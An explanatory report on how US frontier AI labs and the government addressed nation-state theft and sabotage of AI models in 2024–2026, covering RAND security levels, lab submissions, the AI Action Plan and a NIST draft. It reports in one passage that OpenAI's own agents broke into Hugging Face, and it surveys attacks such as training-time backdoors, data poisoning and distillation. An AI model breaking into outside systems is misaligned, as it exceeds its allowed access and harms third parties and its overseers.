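# Securing US frontier AI against nation-states: what the labs asked for and what the government adopted, 2024–2025

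## What it takes to protect an AI project from a state

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the leading American ones. At first, each lab's own security staff handled the work of keeping intruders out. In 2024 and 2025 it became a question of national policy, as researchers, the companies and two US administrations argued for protecting advanced AI from foreign governments, which can put more people, money and time into an attack than criminals can.

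A lab trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips in a data centre. This produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. They need the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power, which at 2024 prices cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

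### What a state might be after

Theft of a model's weights gets the most discussion, but a lab's algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how that go into training, are smaller and harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reported that between 2012 and 2023 better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Some of those methods fit in a few lines of code. Experts at the team's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

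Stolen weights can be used immediately, without further research, but they provide only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen method stays useful across generations of models, but only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to exploit it.

A state might also want the project to fail, or to produce something subtly wrong. It could corrupt the training data, tamper with the model, or interrupt the training run. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weight security, gives the example of a foreign power planting hidden backdoors to use in wartime. He observes that the company has little commercial reason to look for them, because they would not hurt its profits in peacetime. The bluntest option is to destroy the data centre, or the power and cooling that keep it running.

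Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a state able to build good models of its own could still have reason to sabotage a rival lab. Once AI models do much of the research that produces the next models, progress may accelerate, and a lab that loses a few weeks then may never catch up. On this view, the incentive to sabotage rises as rivals draw level, even though there is less left to steal. Thiergart conceded that nobody knows how long this critical period would last, and the argument is a forecast that rests on no observed case.

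Security engineers sort these dangers by the aim they threaten: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Stealing weights or secrets breaches confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read what they should not. Corrupting a training run breaches integrity, which means that outsiders cannot alter what they should not. Stopping the run or wrecking the building breaches availability, which means that the system works when its owner needs it. A measure that protects confidentiality may do nothing for integrity or availability.

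Take a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes. Through a link capped at one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would need about six months to get out, which gives the defenders a fair chance of noticing. But a poisoned document travels in the opposite direction, in with the training data, and the cap never touches it. (It is not much use for algorithmic secrets either. A page of pseudocode would cross the same link in a fraction of a second.)

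Keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, as is often advised, gives a thief fewer places to look but puts availability at risk, because a saboteur has less to destroy. Guards, staff vetting and supplier checks help against both theft and sabotage, but a lab can get much better at preventing one without getting better at preventing the other.

### RAND's attackers and levels

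Most of the later debate uses vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published through RAND in May 2024. They studied theft and left out the poisoning of training data because they thought it unlikely to be part of a plan to steal weights. They also left integrity and availability, which they considered important, for others to study.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Many exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software, weak passwords, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, or reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. A lab that closes most of these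 routes is still exposed, because in most cases an attacker needs only one.

The attackers fall into five classes of "operational capacity", and each has a matching security level (SL) that aims to withstand it.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
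| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
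| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, with skills ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The gap between the last two rows matters for policy. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are rare, and a lab would face one only if a government considered the lab's models among the most valuable targets anywhere.

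For each class, experts estimated the chance that a single operation could carry out each attack against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (above 80 percent). Tricking an employee (social engineering) scores 3 even for amateurs. Placing a job candidate scores 1 for the three lower classes, 3 for OC4 (a standard state operation) and 5 for OC5 (a top-priority one). Eight attacks follow this general pattern, out of reach below OC4 but feasible for states, and a company that has worried only about criminals may not have planned for any of them. Reaching into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside, scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5.

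The researchers describe these numbers as the rough centre of opinion among the specialists they consulted, who largely agreed about weak attackers but much less about states. If anything, the scores may be too low, because the public learns of only a fraction of state operations. Many national-security specialists told the researchers that most of the operations they knew about had never become public.

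The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good industry practice, applied thoroughly. SL3 adds defences against the lab's own staff and reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, the lab builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software.

SL5 would change how a lab works. In RAND's benchmark, the weights, except when in production use, sit on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. Anyone who approaches the weights is supervised. Protection matches what the US government requires for its most closely held classified information, and hardware and software come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. Security also takes priority over availability, so staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network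 even to fix a critical production fault. As a result, an attack meant only to cause an outage might cause a longer one.

Even SL5 offers only modest assurance. A system meets one of the four lower levels if it can "likely" thwart that level's class of attacker, whereas it meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it thwarts most operations by the attackers in that class.

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. Labs earn their money by answering queries over the internet, and the researchers did not believe that standard products and practices could defend a connected system against a determined, capable state. The missing pieces included specialised hardware that would let a model respond to users while its weights stayed locked inside the device. Nevo and colleagues thought that developing and installing the necessary measures might take "e.g., five years", a figure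 given more as an illustration than an estimate. They doubted that this work would happen unless somebody asked for it, and expected the labs to need help from the national security agencies.

Some of the experts would have rejected any attempt to define the highest security levels. A few thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether limits on output speed can work without crippling legitimate use. SL5 is therefore a considered guess about what would stop the best attackers. The researchers did not offer it as a standard, and a first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came only in 2026.

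A year later, in May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was an informal impression from someone whose work is to push for more security, and labs do not publish the information needed to check it. Nevo, writing after the RAND report, also thought SL5 was years away and knew of no facility that could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a state's top-priority operation. By then he had widened the goal to a national programme that would protect AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, so "SL5" in later documents can mean considerably more than it did in the 2024 benchmark.

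### How the demand reached Washington

RAND had written mainly for security teams and officials. The subject reached a far larger audience days later, on 4 June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) recounts his prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, would arrive around 2027.

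Aschenbrenner argued for stronger security because of what he expected to happen next. In the outline that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduced, hundreds of millions of AGIs take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence decides military competition between states. He expected governments to send their best spies if they came to believe this, and he thought the labs were hopelessly unready. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his essay's chapter on security, he complained that the labs compared themselves with "random tech startups" when they should have compared themselves with key national defence projects.

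*Situational Awareness* argued that the labs had to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately, because they were already working out the key methods for AGI. It held that they had a few years to prepare to secure model weights, since losing GPT-4's weights was tolerable and the ones that mattered were those of an eventual AGI. The essay also connected security to safety. According to a reader's summary, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, American precautions become mostly irrelevant if somebody else steals an AGI's weights, because the thief can train the safeguards away.

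Critics questioned Aschenbrenner's premises. Kannegieter thought the assumptions behind the timeline needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a political objection, arguing that his description of AI as a dangerous contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. A later date for AGI would weaken his argument about weights, because the deadline for securing them would also be later. It would weaken his argument about secrets less, because a training method stolen now is useful now. How useful it is depends on how long it gives an advantage, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out is years for some innovations and only weeks for others.

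The essay's influence is easier to establish than its accuracy. A 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, credits it with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence from Silicon Valley conversations into the mainstream.

The Biden administration set out the federal government's position on 24 October 2024 in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said foreign states were "almost certainly" aiming to obtain American AI advances through research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage, and to use them for their own ends. The memorandum made it US policy to protect the AI intellectual property and related infrastructure of companies, universities and civil society, with government help where necessary.

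Three orders followed from that. Staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes to help agencies better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and the chip industry behind it. The Director's office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It and other agencies were to keep reducing those risks afterwards. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or "critical technical artifacts", a category that includes model weights.

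The memorandum's scope was wider than RAND's. Its definition of AI security covers physical attacks and damage as well as theft, and its supply-chain order explicitly includes disruption. But the memorandum demanded less. All three orders were directed at government bodies, and none set a security level for labs to reach. Both deadlines expired after President Biden left office on 20 January 2025, the first by two days, so follow-through was left to his successor.

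RAND, Aschenbrenner and the White House disagreed about urgency and method, but all wanted to make the most important AI projects harder for a foreign state to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, would work only while such projects remained vulnerable to sabotage. This raises the question of whether a state should want its AI projects to be invulnerable.

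## What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the government for in March 2025

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made American "global dominance" in AI the aim of US policy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI on 13 March. Both described a contest with China and asked for help from the intelligence agencies. Anthropic devoted a chapter to the security of frontier labs, while OpenAI included a few security measures among proposals about regulation, trade and government contracts.

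### Anthropic: one theft could undo the chip controls

Anthropic (2025) began by forecasting "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It meant a system that equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as an office worker does, works on a task alone for days or weeks, and can run laboratory equipment through digital connections. The company has roughly kept to that date. In the October 2026 edition of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) thought it plausible that from early 2027 its systems could take over or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, though this is again a company's forecast about its own products.

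Anthropic next argued that such models are worth stealing. Individual AI systems were already valued in the high billions of dollars. A state under US export controls had a further motive, because the controls deny it advanced chips and a stolen model would give it the results of work done on those chips. Anthropic concluded that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

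This argument is convincing for training, because a thief can skip it. It is less convincing for running the model, because the supply of chips limits how many copies of a stolen model can work at once. If the power of advanced AI comes from running very many copies (Anthropic's own image was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"), chip controls would still hurt a state that had stolen the weights. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in the same submission. It wanted to stop sales of the H20 to China. That chip is weaker than the leading H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which is what a thief would need it for.

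The argument also assumes that the controls were working. Anthropic said they had effectively constrained America's competitors. A week later, OpenAI told the same office that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just released a strong reasoning model, showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

Four of Anthropic's eight security requests concern intelligence. It wanted classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, modelled on the centres through which operators of critical infrastructure share warnings. The channels would carry threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers' identities, methods and targets, and reports of foreign actors misusing AI models. Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances so that company staff could read the classified material. Specialists had told RAND that most state operations never become public,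 so a lab has few other ways to learn about the threats it faces. The other two requests were for joint monitoring of adversaries' capabilities with US agencies and their partners in the Five Eyes alliance, and for foreign AI development to become a top intelligence priority. These would do less for a lab's defences, since they would mainly inform Washington about its rivals' progress.

Two more requests went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One was for cyber and physical security standards written for the chip clusters that train and run AI models, and the other was for technical standards for confidential computing.

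Confidential computing prevents an intruder from reading a model's weights while a processor is using them. A lab can encrypt its weights on a disk or while they cross a network, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can then copy them. A chip built for confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Before it receives the decryption key, the chip sends a signed statement of what software it is running, so a tampered machine should never get the key. The lab still has to trust the chip's maker, and the technique does not protect against someone cutting the power.

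Anthropic asked for standards for confidential computing, a technology it was still considering for itself a year later. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, contains a February 2026 list of candidate research projects, including a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of model development. That April, the company chose two other projects.

Anthropic's last two requests were for procurement rules that would reward stronger security in systems sold to the federal government, and for a study of the advanced security that "highly agentic" models, which act on their own over long tasks, might need. The Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence would conduct the study. Anthropic wanted to ensure "sufficient control over" these models as well as their security, so a lab would have to consider what the model itself might do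 in addition to the threat from intruders. Anthropic did not say what the security and control requirements might be.

None of the eight requests would require a lab to reach a particular level of security. Procurement rules would bind only companies that sell to the government. Anthropic was more open to requirements on testing, and said developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security.

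Anthropic's submission focuses mainly on theft. It refers to sabotage most clearly in the chapter on energy, where Anthropic warned that American developers might move their training or their weights to countries offering cheap power. It said foreign governments could disrupt or coerce developers there, as well as steal from them.

### OpenAI: threat intelligence in exchange for cooperation

OpenAI's submission (Lehane, 2025) has five chapters: relief from state regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. It has no chapter on protecting the labs. Throughout, OpenAI warns that China, which it describes as determined to lead the world in AI by 2030, could pull ahead while American companies wait for permits and comply with local laws.

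The first chapter of OpenAI's submission proposes a bargain that includes protection from foreign spies. Companies would voluntarily share what they know about AI's risks and capabilities with a federal body under the Commerce Department, perhaps a remodelled US AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get a single "front door" to the government, protection for the information they shared, an easier path to government contracts, classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage, and relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, and acknowledged that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

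That relief could have reduced security, because OpenAI wanted participating companies exempt from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its example was California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorised access. Because OpenAI's proposal included no federal duty to replace such rules, a company could have received warnings about spies with no obligation to act on them.

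Both companies asked for faster clearances. Anthropic wanted them for individuals, to help industry and the agencies work together. OpenAI wanted faster facility clearances, which authorise a company to do classified work and can take a year or more, so that labs could build custom models for the national security agencies. It also wanted to shorten the federal security review of cloud products, which took 12 to 18 months, because it saw no clear evidence that the review protected government data any better. Anthropic hoped to use government purchasing to raise security standards, while OpenAI mostly saw the security process as an obstacle to purchasing.

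OpenAI was most specific about data centres abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but admit more countries to the first. It suggested conditions for data centres there:

- no links with the military or intelligence services of third-tier countries, which include China;
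- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips;
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in first-tier countries;
- controls on cybersecurity, model weights and personnel, which governments would keep up to date and ideally coordinate.

Under OpenAI's proposal, second-tier countries, those with a record of letting controlled chips reach China and its allies, would need extra safeguards, including mechanisms in the hardware itself. OpenAI also mentioned unauthorised "influence or access to data center operations", which could cover sabotage by an insider as well as theft. But it proposed no equivalent conditions for data centres in the United States. It was also less supportive than Anthropic of restricting exports of model weights. Anthropic recommended restrictions on certain weights, while Lehane wrote of controls on weights "if any" and wanted them balanced against the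 spread of American models.

Neither company asked for protection against missiles or for underground data centres. Anthropic's request for physical security standards comes closest, but it does not mention military attack. OpenAI proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise certain orders, to get transformers and turbines to data centres faster, but it did not mention guarding that equipment once it arrived.

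The industry's joint submission asked for even less. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, sent it on 14 March. *FMF Response* (2025) supports testing, international standards and sharing information with national security agencies, but does not ask for help against states that want to steal weights. Anthropic's eight requests were therefore its own, and went well beyond what the companies asked for together.

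### Copying a model without stealing its weights

A rival can copy some of a model's capabilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The developer needs only accounts with the service, which it can open under false names if it is barred. A cap on data leaving the lab's network does not prevent this, because the lab sells those answers to customers.

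Neither company's submission mentions distillation, although the problem was already public when they wrote to the White House. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, spoke of "substantial evidence" of distillation when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Anthropic's proposed intelligence channels could have carried reports of distillation, but the rest of its security programme would have done little to slow it.

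In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Lawfare. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory also lists which models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

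China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls the accusations groundless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The US agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but they object to the scale and to the extraction of capabilities that American companies restrict. The spokesperson's reply, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the disguised accounts. The American charge that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing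 ordered them.

This weakens Anthropic's export-control argument but doesn't refute it. If Chinese firms can get part of what restricted chips produced by paying for a model's answers, securing the weights prevents only one kind of leak. Even a lab at RAND's highest security level would still be exposed to this one as long as it sold access to its best models.

But a distilled model only imitates the original, and in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that such copies lack the original's full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A rival also needs its own chips to train the copy, and it can distill only a model that it can query. Stolen weights would give it the original, possibly before release. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in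 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. The public could not yet query Astra, so a rival could not have distilled it instead of stealing it. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger for unreleased models like Astra than for models already on sale.

### Which attackers the labs planned to stop themselves

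Two months after asking for the government's help, Anthropic put its own stricter security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), into effect for the first time. ASL-3 is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. It was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's report on the new measures described more than 100 new controls. For example, anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

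Anthropic aimed to stop attackers including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state-backed hackers who used broad methods and were not targeting the company in particular. The May 2025 version of its policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, through new attack techniques or by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. This last exclusion was partly new, because an earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

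So ASL-3 left out the attackers who had featured most in Anthropic's March submission. Anthropic's stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. ASL-3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons, which a major state can make without a chatbot's help. But in March, Anthropic had worried that a state would gain the economic and strategic value of the model itself, and its reason for the exemption does not address that harm. The two positions are compatible if the submission was a request for help with attackers whom the company did not expect to stop alone. However, Anthropic did not mention in the submission that it would soon exclude these attackers from its own standard.

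Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) addresses the strongest states directly, but in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it separates from what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, every developer make a strong argument that even users backed by "top-tier states" could not cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at RAND's SL4, one level below the level designed to withstand top-priority state operations, so the recommendation may be too weak for the attackers it names.

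Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build defences while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a real difficulty, but it also means that the most demanding standard in the policy binds nobody. The company does promise to research unusual ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers, but it warns in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

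In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October its research had produced prototypes of isolated environments, and it planned to run some models for users in them soon. It had also built a tool that checks whether an answer came from a given set of weights, which would help expose a saboteur who had swapped or altered the model. It had put less work into the matching physical defences, though it added data-centre security to its goals as it began building more of its own data centres.

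OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about whom it expects to keep out. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for a model that reaches "Critical". The safeguards for Critical models have to withstand malicious actors inside or outside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls for OpenAI to discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic does.

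In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its security considerably, which delayed its research. The immediate cause was that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI paused some work, isolated riskier programs from the internet and reduced standing access privileges, mainly to contain its own models. Some of the changes would also slow a foreign spy, but OpenAI did not say how well they would work against a state.

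## What the Action Plan provides and what has come of it

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST directly. Only a handful of the Plan's actions concern protecting American AI projects from foreign states.

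The Plan does not bind agencies or companies. In its introduction, the White House describes the contents as "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025, with comments by researchers at the Washington think tank). The security items have no deadlines, budgets or penalties (full text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Agencies can carry them out with powers they already have, or choose not to.

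### Separate provisions for the military and the labs

The Plan's most demanding security language comes under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". Because the White House expected AI to handle some of the government's most sensitive data, it concluded that the data centres running the models must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5.

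The Action Plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST write new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, with help from industry. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would take part. The plan also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing environments.

The heading and the reasoning both concern places where the government runs finished models on secret data, not the clusters where labs train new ones. This is a weakness even from the military's point of view, because a spy could copy a model's weights or plant a backdoor during training, without having to attack the fortified building where the military later installs the model.

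The Plan also recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. In a major war, the armed forces might therefore depend on data centres that the high-security provision does not cover.

The Action Plan devotes one section to the labs, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", which makes a single recommendation. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies should work with leading American developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other risks. The companies would provide the protection, with help from the agencies. The Action Plan does not specify how much security a lab should have or which attackers it should be able to stop. The wording could cover sabotage but does not mention it.

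The White House treated government and commercial sites alike on equipment. It wanted American AI computing to use American products, and the supporting power and telecommunications systems to contain no software or relevant hardware from foreign adversaries. This is the closest the Plan comes to protecting commercial labs from sabotage. For example, a compromised controller in a substation could let an attacker halt a training run without reaching the model. The Plan calls for a prohibition but does not specify which agency would enforce it.

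The Action Plan also recommends an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats across the country's critical infrastructure sectors. The White House did not say whether frontier labs would belong to it.

The second is for agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS welcomed the idea, saying that the intelligence agencies usually look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home, and that the two rarely combine their analyses.

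The Plan's support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, conflicts with the aim of keeping models from foreign states. The White House let each developer decide whether to release its weights but wanted the government to create "a supportive environment for open models", because they might become standard in business and research around the world. A foreign state can copy such a model on the day of its release, so the developer can keep only the training methods secret.

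Releasing open models conflicts with protecting frontier models only if American developers release their most capable ones, but the White House wanted America to have "leading open models". The Action Plan's section on open models sets no capability level above which developers should keep their weights private. In July 2025, Caleb Withers of CNAS thought the more pressing problem was that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

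### How Anthropic's requests fared

Of Anthropic's eight security requests, only one has a full counterpart in the Plan.

| Anthropic's request, March 2025 | Counterpart in the Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies | Partial: the AI-ISAC, for critical infrastructure, and general cooperation with developers |
| Faster security clearances for lab staff | None |
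| Joint monitoring of adversaries' AI with US agencies and Five Eyes partners | Partial: US agencies share intelligence on foreign projects, with no role for allies |
| Foreign AI development as a top intelligence priority | Yes |
| NIST standards for the cyber and physical security of chip clusters | Partial: standards for high-security data centres, under a heading about military and intelligence use |
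| NIST standards for confidential computing | None |
| Procurement rules that reward stronger security | None: the new rule for buying language models concerns ideological bias |
| A study of security for "highly agentic" models | None: the nearest item is a research programme on controlling AI systems and making them robust |

The requests that would have changed a lab's own defences got partial answers or none.

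Anthropic nevertheless welcomed the Plan on the day it came out and said many of the Plan's recommendations reflected the company's own. Its examples were mostly about energy, government use of AI, research and testing. Anthropic praised "security coordination" in general terms but did not address its own eight requests one by one.

Anthropic's main complaints were the lack of basic transparency requirements for developers and the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again. It argued that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can do while answering.

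### A draft from NIST

The standards work became visible a year after the Plan, when NIST held an online workshop with CAISI and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme on 22 and 23 July 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop the standards that the Plan had called for.

The agenda from NIST (2026) included opening remarks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a CAISI talk on a framework for a data-centre security standard. RAND presented an "SL3 Standard", and Thiergart presented SL5. These talks brought RAND's levels to the people writing federal guidance, but they do not mean that NIST has adopted the levels.

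Four days after the workshop ended, NIST released a draft of Special Publication 800-239. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for dangers that this guidance misses. It covers commercial facilities that train models as well as those that run them, which is a broader reading of the Plan's call for standards than the Plan's heading suggests.

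Guo and Tomlinson list threats of both theft and sabotage. An insider might copy the weights or poison the training data, and they count autonomous AI agents as insiders too. States might tamper with servers or chips before delivery, which is hard to rule out because manufacturers often source components globally. An attacker could also corrupt firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, and keep access even after the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls everything else.

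Guo and Tomlinson recommend several measures:

- logging users' questions and the model's answers, to catch rivals who are distilling the model;
- checking every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network;
- using confidential computing and chips that verify software before running it;
- requiring a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service;
- building in spare hardware and saved checkpoints, so that a training run lasting weeks can survive failures.

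The last measure mainly addresses ordinary breakdowns, which happen daily or even hourly in the largest facilities, but it would also make some sabotage less damaging. An attacker could still stop everything by cutting the power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave those systems to a separate project, along with the buildings, staff and supply chain.

A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as implementing the Plan's call for new technical standards. That description is generous, because Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines and say that AI data centres still lack established standards. They also do not define levels of protection that an operator could meet or fail to meet.

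Even a final version would not bind the sites that matter most here. Companies can choose whether to use the guidance. By law, NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The military and intelligence data centres in the Plan's heading would largely fall into that category. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. In late August, NIST's record for Guo and Tomlinson's draft showed no final version.

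### Threat sharing and the 2026 task force

Work on the AI-ISAC moved more slowly. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He told the same industry audience that the government wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The agencies issued their September warning about Chinese distillation without the centre, but the warning was public, and Anthropic had also asked for classified channels.

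On 29 September 2026 the president issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the White House released an accord with industry alongside the order and that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

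Days later, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later CISA still had no visible part, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

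On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. These reports would cover attacks that use AI, so a lab would not necessarily learn from them who was trying to steal its models.

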